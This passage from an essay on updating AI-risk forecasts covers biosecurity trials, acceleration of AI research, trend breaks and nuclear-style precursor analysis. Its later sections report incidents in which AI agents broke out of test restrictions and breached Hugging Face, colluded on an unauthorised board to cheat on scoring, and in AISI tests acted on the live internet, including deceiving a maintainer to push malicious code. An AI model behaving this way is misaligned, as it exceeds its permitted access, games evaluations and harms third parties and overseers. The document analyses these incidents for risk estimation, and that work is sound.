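This looks like a small response to a large surprise, since the success rate with language models was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted. The forecasters' estimates for an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, help to judge whether the response was too small. Their median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the language-model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did (with the internet group still at 5%), and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold difference in success went with roughly a twofold difference in risk. By the same ratio, a result one fifth of what was expected would cut an estimate of 0.3% to about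 0.13%.

A sensible reason for stopping at 0.2% is that the real trial used models from 2025, which are weaker evidence of what attackers could use in 2028 than the 2026 models in the imagined trials. It also makes sense that risk changes less than laboratory success does, because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and better help for novices does little to change the risk from accidents in professional laboratories.

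The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had the least reason to be surprised by its result, yet their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than the full group's. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts between the surveys, and the range of answers narrowed. Some of the revision may therefore come from people moving towards the group, which isn't evidence about biology. A better design would record forecasters' new estimates after showing them the trial result but before showing them one another's forecasts.

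### Combining a written test with a human trial

By mid-2025, the written test suggested a fivefold increase in risk, while the laboratory trial suggested little change. Averaging the results would be a mistake because the two studies measure different steps in causing an epidemic.

| Step | Evidence | Finding for mid-2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a failed procedure on paper | Virology Capabilities Test | o3 matched a top team of virologists |
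| Choosing the right DNA and method | Reanalysis of the trial | 29 of 60 novices ended up with a workable plan |
| Carrying out the core laboratory work | Trial | No significant benefit for novices |
| Getting materials and avoiding detection | Neither | Unknown |
| Wanting to cause an epidemic | Neither | Unknown |

Other evidence shows the same gap between knowing and doing. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of digital biology tasks. In medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

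A forecaster also shouldn't multiply the 4.16 by the trial's 1.42. The trial's participants had to use the models to work out what to do before they did it, so the 1.42 already includes any benefit from better knowledge. For novices using mid-2025 models, the trial should largely replace the written test as evidence about the laboratory steps.

The written test matters more for people who already have good laboratory skills, because they can spot bad advice and a hard troubleshooting problem may be their main obstacle. The trial included no experienced biologists, so its result is no reason to lower the estimate for this group.

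It is also unclear how long a lack of hands-on skill will hold novices back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned cell culture without AI. But very few people completed the whole core sequence. Machines could take over some of the remaining work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote a procedure for assembling DNA and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot.

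The same approach gives a rough estimate for newer models. Suppose a 2026 model gave all 60 people in the DNA task a workable plan, and 41% of them then succeeded at the bench. About 25 would finish instead of 12, roughly doubling the success rate. If nothing else changed, the share completing all the core tasks would rise from 5.2% to about 11%. Interpolating between the forecasters' answers for 5% and 25% gives an annual risk of about 0.4%, up from 0.3%.

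The figure could be too high, because the people who failed to choose the right DNA may also have been worse at lab work. It could be too low if newer models also help with the other tasks or help skilled attackers. The forecasters expected only 7% of the language-model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If a new trial found 25%, that would be a surprise, and the forecasters' existing median of 0.7% could be used.

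### A second case: AI that speeds up AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried the same method on a different danger. Shortly after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, they reported a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

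Effective compute accounts for both computing power and improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an older one, and its methods need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

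The condition has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and almost exactly 1 for the experts. It would shrink the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so a test of month-long projects would be well worth running. METR takes this as partial support for the idea that the length of the tasks an AI can handle helps predict whether it can automate research.

A result on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would be much less useful. Both groups said a score above human level would barely change their forecasts, because many of them already expected such a score by 2027.

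The survey also asked about four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every outcome, and the experts' was above 18%. When they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed very low. Many experts thought rapid acceleration implied AI with general human-level ability, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects. A better test of AI research skill could settle much of their disagreement about acceleration, but very little of their disagreement about its effects.

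## Telling a one-off result from a change in trend

Dangerous-capability results often form a series, with a new point each time a developer releases a model. When a score comes in well above the line through the earlier points, a forecaster can read it in three ways:

- Noise: the model is no better than the trend predicted, and luck or a quirk of the tasks raised its score.
- A jump in level: the model really is better, but progress will continue at the old rate from this higher starting point.
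- A faster rate: ability is now growing more quickly, so later models will pull further and further away from the old line.

Suppose the length of tasks AI can handle has been doubling every 4.7 months, and a forecaster expects it to reach a dangerous length in five years. Six months after the last measurement, a new model handles tasks twice as long as the trend predicted.

| Reading | Doubling time from now on | Time until AI reaches the dangerous length |
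|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.7 months | 5 years |
| Jump in level | 4.7 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Faster rate | 2.6 months | 2 years 7 months |

A one-off jump of one doubling brings every later date forward by 4.7 months but leaves the growth rate unchanged. If the rate itself has changed, the task length doubled about 2.3 times in those six months (the 1.3 doublings the trend predicted plus one more), or once every 2.6 months. At that rate, the remaining 11.8 doublings would take 31 months.

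A one-off jump that brings everything forward by five months should hardly change a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. A faster rate of progress matters much more, because it raises the odds of the rapid-progress scenario, which the 2026 panel's experts considered much more dangerous.

We need scores from later models to tell whether the surprising score reflects a one-time jump or a faster rate of improvement. After a jump, later scores should stay about one doubling above the old trend line. At the faster rate, the gap would grow by another two doublings a year.

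### AISI's cyber series

AISI estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a five-year projection, this revision makes the final task length about 40 times longer.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored far above both trends. AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether they were "an isolated break" or part of a new, faster trend. It had tested its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one earlier model at a time, which gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It couldn't do much to check any new trend, which would rest on two models released within weeks of each other.

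GPT-5.5's result should still change how forecasters interpret Mythos Preview's. Suppose a forecaster had given noise a 30% chance, a jump 40% and a faster rate 30%. She thinks a second developer's model had a 5% chance of doing as well within weeks if Mythos Preview's score was noise, and a 50% chance otherwise. After GPT-5.5's result, her figures become about 4%, 55% and 41%. She can nearly rule out noise, but the odds between a jump and a faster rate are still 4 to 3, because she considered the second result equally likely under both.

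This assumes the two scores don't share a source of error. If AISI's longest tasks happened to suit all recent models, GPT-5.5 would have done well on them too, and its score would be little evidence that the other score wasn't noise.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's own page from May gives 3, which is the figure to use. The difference means little with so few attempts, and AISI doesn't use its simulated networks to calculate the doubling time.

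Later models have kept improving. The two Astra models' success on AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, is evidence against a jump followed by a standstill. But success on a new range doesn't give a doubling time, so it can't show whether models are improving at the old rate or a faster one.

### The same model on other measures

Whether Mythos Preview was above trend depends on the measure. Including it barely changed the doubling time AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks, from 4.2 months to 4. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, the model was clearly above trend.

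Anthropic tried to measure the acceleration by fitting one line up to a chosen model and another after it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the results, shows how much the measured acceleration depends on which model is chosen.

| Where the new line starts | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

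Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so a trend line that starts at Opus 4.6 will be very steep after a gain of about 8 points, whether the gain came from noise, a jump or a faster rate. Forecasters should be suspicious of any new trend that starts just before the result that made people look for one.

A reader commenting on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, had continued the earlier trend, which seemed to be evidence of a one-off jump. They suggested that Mythos Preview might have gained from being a larger model, which would raise the level once without changing the rate of progress.

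By November there was more data. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the ratio on Anthropic's index is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

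The evidence for a change in trend depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate since. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

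This is fairly good evidence of a faster rate at one company, on one index, but weaker evidence of a faster rate for AI as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, gives a ratio of 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

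### Weighting a new reading against the old estimate

A forecaster who can't yet tell what a surprising result means can still revise the estimated rate by a sensible amount. The standard formula is

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × surprise

where the surprise is the new reading minus the old estimate, and

*K* = prior variance / (prior variance + measurement variance)

The prior variance is the square of the standard deviation of the old estimate, which measures how unsure the forecaster was before the result. The measurement variance does the same for the new reading. *K* lies between 0 and 1. If the old estimate was very uncertain and the reading is precise, *K* is close to 1 and the forecaster should mostly adopt the reading. If the reading is much noisier than the old estimate, *K* is close to 0. (Engineers call *K* the Kalman gain. It is the weight that makes the variance of the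 new estimate as small as possible, provided the errors in the old estimate and the reading are independent.)

Doublings a year are easier to work with than months per doubling. A doubling time of 4.7 months is 12/4.7, or 2.55 doublings a year. Suppose the forecaster's standard deviation on that figure is 0.5. Results from two new models then give an estimate of 5 doublings a year, or one every 2.4 months, but with a standard deviation of 1.5. These standard deviations are illustrative and don't come from AISI.

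*K* = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1

new estimate = 2.55 + 0.1 × (5 − 2.55) ≈ 2.8

The doubling time falls from 4.7 months to about 4.3. The forecaster is also slightly more certain, because the new variance is (1 − *K*) times the old one, or 0.225.

If a second, independent reading also gives 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the calculation starts from the revised figures. *K* is now 0.225 / (0.225 + 2.25), or about 0.09, and the estimate rises to 3.0. The last column below compares each estimate's projected task length five years from now with the original projection.

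| Estimate | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Projected task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new readings | 2.55 | 4.7 months | 1 |
| After one reading of 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 months | 2.3 times as long |
| After two readings of 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 months | 4.7 times as long |
| Adopting the reading outright | 5 | 2.4 months | 4,900 times as long |

Adopting the new reading outright therefore means making a very large claim about the world in five years based on a few months of data. Ignoring it is also a mistake, though a much smaller one on these assumptions.

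The answer depends heavily on the prior standard deviation. If a forecaster were as unsure about the old rate as about the new reading, *K* would be 0.5 and the forecast would move to 3.8 doublings a year, or one every 3.2 months. A prior standard deviation of 0.5 may well have been too small, given that AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter.

The formula also assumes that the true rate stays the same. Under that assumption, it would take about 13 independent readings of 5 to bring the estimate up to 4. If the rate can change, the forecaster should add variance to the old estimate before each new reading, which raises *K* and gives recent results more weight.

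A one-off jump in the level of capability can look like a faster rate of improvement. An extra doubling adds two doublings a year to a rate measured over six months, but only half a doubling a year to one measured over two years. Measuring over a longer period reduces the effect of a one-off jump, but a real change in the rate then takes longer to notice. A forecaster can reduce the problem by estimating the current level and the rate separately, and mostly revising the level until later models show a growing gap from the earlier trend.

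### Where the formula breaks

The measurement variance has to describe how far the reading could be from the truth in either direction, which it can't do for a saturated test because the result is only a lower bound. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token cap, so its limit is probably beyond the suite's longest tasks, but the forecaster can't tell how far beyond. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon at all.

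New, harder tasks solve this problem, but their results aren't directly comparable with results on the old tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, compared with an earlier expectation of about 4 times. A twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. An evaluator who switched from METR's suite to these tasks partway through a series would see that much apparent progress from the switch alone. To join the two parts of the series, the evaluator has to run some of the old models on the new tasks.

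The kind of task may affect how fast AI time horizons grow as well as how long they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on real tasks inside the company. He finds that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated METR trend, and that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening. Redwood Research also finds shorter horizons on companies' internal tasks than on METR's suite, but it puts the difference at a factor of 2 or 3 and sees no rapid growth in it. If Naam is right, a growth rate measured on tidy benchmark tasks shouldn't be used unadjusted in a forecast of real-world harm, however precise the measurement is.

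Readings may also share a source of error. The second reading in the worked example counted for almost as much as the first because its error was independent. Errors aren't independent when two models use similar training methods and take the same six long tasks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the two readings together would give an estimate of about 2.8 doublings a year, almost the same as one reading alone.

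Selective publication can make a trend seem to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose the true rate is still 2.55 and readings have a standard deviation of 1.5, but people only publish or pass on readings above 4. About one reading in six will be that high by chance, and those will average 4.8. A forecaster who doesn't know about the other readings will see a series of high results that seem to confirm each other.

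METR's work at Anthropic has a related weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out anything that might speed up its competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid acceleration who thinks the report "is missing too much". Readers can't tell whether the missing material would strengthen or weaken the case for acceleration, so they should use a larger measurement variance than METR's staff, who saw the evidence, would need.

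### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach various milestones and revises its forecasts several times a year. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up very quickly. Its forecasts cover capabilities rather than catastrophes, but they show how changes in the data and changes in the forecasting model can both change a predicted date.

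AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from a new assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. A reader who saw only the dates might have thought that AI had progressed more slowly than the group expected.

By April 2026, the forecasts had moved back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

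The dates hardly changed in August, although the group had done a lot of work on the model. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive: company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for each method and the group acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

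The group also made two changes that were not based on new evidence about AI. It fixed an approximation that would have made its predictions too fast, and it allowed for the time needed to train new models with improved methods, which slowed the predicted progress after the Automated Coder.

The August update shows how to correct for a jump. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The group tracks the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. That figure rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey came after Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's index. The group therefore recalculated as if a model that good had arrived when the old trend predicted, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

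The correction changes the forecast a lot. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

| Doubling time | Reason for using it | Speed-up reaches 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Surveys at face value | Spring 2027 |
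| 3.5 months | Correcting for Mythos Preview | Late 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median, partly deferring to colleagues | Spring 2028 |

The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

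All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would prefer a team made up only of AI researchers to the best human researchers working without AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his median for this milestone had been around 2030. The comparison has to use the same milestone, because comparing the November date with the April date for an Automated Coder would confuse a change in the forecast with a difference between milestones.

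To see what METR's finding implied, the group took its existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later. The November figure alone fits many futures in which the speed-up was already growing extremely fast. Adding the May figure gives a growth rate over those six months, which rules out some of the fastest.

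The filtered model still takes the 1.7 as given. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.24. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so the low end of METR's range would hardly have surprised him. A forecaster using METR's results should average over the whole range instead of filtering on 1.7.

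Some of the evidence was also older than the report. Zvi points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. Anyone who had already revised their forecast in response should have revised it again only for what METR added, mainly an outside check and results from newer models.

The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from staff reports of how much AI helps them, which METR considers very weak evidence. The broad shift towards earlier dates depends heavily on METR's reading of Anthropic's data, but not on the model's most speculative part, further acceleration from automation, which the simple methods mostly leave out.

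Lifland and colleagues also looked for why their model's forecast had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion. Their assumption about speed-up before full automation deserves particular attention. In December 2025, they pushed their dates back largely because they expected less of it, but METR's report suggests that a substantial speed-up has already happened.

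## What an incident adds to the long-run estimate

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents running those models got round their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

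Incidents like these are harder to use as evidence than test scores. When AISI gives a model ten attempts at a simulated network, everyone knows the task and the number of attempts. Nobody set the attack on Hugging Face as a task. Something similar could have happened whenever a capable agent got stuck in a test, training run or ordinary job, and nobody knows how often that was, so nobody can calculate a rate. Incidents also tend to have several causes, some of which disappear once the evaluators fix the test. But incidents show what models will do against real defences without being asked, which test scores can't.

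### Dividing an incident into its causes

A forecaster can sort an incident's causes by how far they will carry over to the future:

- Causes peculiar to the test, such as a misconfigured task, count only as far as similar conditions will turn up elsewhere.
- Causes peculiar to one model, such as a habit it picked up in training, count in proportion to the chance that later models will share them.
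- Causes that will recur, such as the tendency of capable agents to look for a way round any obstacle, belong in the long-run estimate at full weight.

When an incident needed several causes at once, it is better to estimate how often it would happen with one cause removed than to give each cause a percentage of the blame. If the incident took both a broken task and a model that kept retrying, fixing either would have prevented it, so the blame can't be divided between them.

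Suppose agents misbehave in 8% of test runs. Half of the runs had a broken task, and the rate was 12% in those and 4% in the others. Fixing the tasks would therefore leave a rate of 4%. Now suppose that models without this model's stubbornness misbehave in only 1% of sound runs, and that the forecaster sees a 30% chance that the next generation will be just as stubborn. The expected rate for the next generation is

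0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

Less than a quarter of the original 8% carries over. The 1.9% applies only to tasks of this kind, so the forecaster also has to ask how much real use resembles them.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

Sorting the causes helps estimate how often an incident will happen again, but not how close it came to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers estimate how close an event came by studying precursors, events in which some of the barriers against an accident failed and the rest held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

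The accident that the programme is concerned with is severe damage to a reactor's core. The NRC has a risk model of each plant, which covers the events that could start an accident, the equipment and people that could stop it, and how often each of them fails. After an event, analysts change the model to match what happened and recalculate the probability of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two versions of this calculation:

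- If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability. This is the probability of core damage given that event and whatever else failed.
- If equipment was out of action but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

If both apply, the NRC uses the higher figure. For barriers that held, it still uses their usual chance of failing in the calculation.

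In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power once every 25 years and then relies on two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the operators still restore power in time in 90% of cases. The normal annual probability of core damage by this route is 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1.6 in a million.

| What happened | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
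| The plant lost power and both generators started | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.00004 |
| The plant lost power and one generator failed | 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.002 |
| One generator was broken for three months, but the plant kept its power | 0.01 × (0.02 − 0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 | 0.00002 |

(The 0.01 in the last row is the chance of losing power in any three months.)

The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if its result is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant one at one in 1,000. The second event in the table is therefore significant. If a single maintenance mistake could have disabled both generators, the analysts might raise the second generator's chance of failing from 2% to 20%, which would make the result 0.02. In a real case from 2002, damage to the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant, together with several other faults, scored 0.006.

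### Comparing the yearly sum with the risk models

The NRC also adds up the results for each year and divides the sum by the reactors' combined years of operation. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) explains that a long-lasting fault counts in every full year it existed, as well as the year it was found.

If the three invented events happened in one year across 100 such plants, the sum would be 0.00206. Divided by 100, that is about 21 in a million per reactor per year, or 13 times the 1.6 in a million the risk model predicts for this route. But across 100 plants, a power loss with one failed generator should happen about once every six years, so one such year doesn't show that the model is wrong.

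The sum also tends to be too high because analysts treat failures as certain and give no credit for successes. In this example, the power losses alone would bring the long-run average to nearly four times the true risk, even if every number in the model were right. The index is therefore more useful for following a trend than for estimating the risk.

Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, describes the programme as a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that plant risk models predict. It can only be partial because the failure rates for the barriers that held come from the same kind of model. The precursors add a record of how often the other barriers fail. The NRC (1998) noted that boiling-water reactors had produced less than their share of precursors, and that plant studies had also generally given them a lower risk of core damage. From 2009 to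 2018, though, they produced 60 of the 138 precursors while making up about a third of the reactors. A count of precursors doesn't measure total risk, but a change like this is a good reason to re-examine the models.

The number of precursors can be misleading because a few of them account for most of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) attributes about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors of the past decade to two of them.

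### One breach by 700 agents

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on a cyber test, intending them to work alone. About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

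A forecaster should count this as one event with a common cause, because the agents mostly ran the same model, got stuck on the same kind of task and read one another's messages. Multiplying together a likelihood ratio of 1.01 for each of the 700 agents would count the same evidence 700 times and give a ratio of over 1,000. The number of agents is still useful evidence of how far such behaviour can spread and how much agents can do together.

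Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents wouldn't give a useful rate either, because an agent was far more likely to join if it had found the message board. A better unit is a batch of agents that share the same systems, but it is unclear how many comparable batches have run without trouble.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the outside investigation make it possible to sort the main causes.

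| Cause | Evidence | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that may have had no solution | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved | Partly, since ordinary users also set impossible tasks |
| Reduced safeguards | OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have | Mostly to other tests and to people who remove safeguards |
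| One very persistent model | An internal research model drove the attack | As far as later models share the trait |
| Training that reinforced cheating | Attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run behind this model | Fully, unless developers change how they train |
| Missed warnings | Related behaviour began in May | Fully, unless developers get better at noticing it |

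By these figures, a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. This suggests that better tasks would have prevented most of the trouble in this test. But an agent working for a real company will sometimes get an impossible task too, and its user may not know it's impossible.

The evidence on the model is also mixed. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale. So persistence seems to have been much stronger in one model, but it wasn't unique to that model. OpenAI also acknowledges that AI systems have been finding unintended ways to score well for at least a decade.

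Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and fixed known weaknesses, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. This is good evidence that the behaviour didn't depend on a single technical fault. But the forecaster shouldn't count the events of May and June as separate incidents, because they came from the same training programme and systems.

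The outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier events in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A precursor analysis depends on knowing which barriers failed and which held, and the public has only OpenAI's own account of much of that. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

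### A rate from 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a known number of attempts: 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

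| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in these ten runs but doesn't treat them as separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained effort. The ten runs aren't fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The true intervals are therefore wider than those in the table.

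If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, there would be a less than 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten cases. Part of the cause therefore seems specific to Mythos 5. The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it would be a poor forecast if the runs were divided differently between the models.

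The rates also apply only to AISI's conditions, so multiplying 8% by the number of AI agents in use worldwide wouldn't show how many misbehave. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and not told the agents to leave real people alone. Some prompts were misconfigured, so that the agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation. Evaluators could get a much better idea of which causes matter by repeating the challenge with corrected prompts or an explicit ban on contacting people, and measuring how far the rate falls.

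The second incident also helps to interpret the first. Suppose that after the Hugging Face breach, a forecaster gave even odds that its causes were specific to OpenAI. She thought there was a 60% chance of a similar incident elsewhere within weeks if the causes were general and a 10% chance if they weren't. AISI's incident, which mostly involved an Anthropic model, would raise her probability of general causes from 50% to 86%. She should raise it less if she thinks people were looking harder after OpenAI's disclosure. Both incidents happened in cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

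The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. To turn such a log into rates, companies would also have to record how many runs passed without an incident.

### The barriers that nobody has agreed on

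To score the Hugging Face breach as the NRC would, an analyst needs to know which barriers remained between it and a catastrophe, and how often each would fail. There is no agreed model of this. The barriers that failed are fairly clear: the separation between agents, the limits on internet access, Hugging Face's defences and, for several days, OpenAI's monitoring. It is much harder to say what else would have had to fail before many people died.

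Suppose two analysts agree that three barriers remained and that the first had a 5% chance of failing. One thinks the other two each had an independent 5% chance of failing, so the chance of all three failing was 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. The other thinks a model able to defeat the first barrier would defeat each of the others half the time, which gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 80. They accept the same facts about the incident, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

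Nuclear analysts have an easier job because core damage has a clear definition, plants test their safety equipment regularly, and the NRC found no new ways for components to fail between 2015 and 2024. AI models change every few months, and a more capable model could weaken several barriers at once. The risk models for cyberattacks and bioterrorism don't help here because they start with a person who intends harm.

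The NRC's history is a reason to start anyway. Its plant models grew out of two sets of simplified diagrams from the early 1980s, according to the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. The first precursor study drew so many comments from government and industry that Science Applications, Inc. formed a team of risk experts to review the study's findings. Reyes reports that by 2005 the NRC's estimates of core damage frequency were within 15% to 20% of the plant operators' own, though the NRC's and operators' models could still share mistakes. However, the NRC had a large reactor risk study to build on, and nothing comparable exists for AI agents that act against their instructions.

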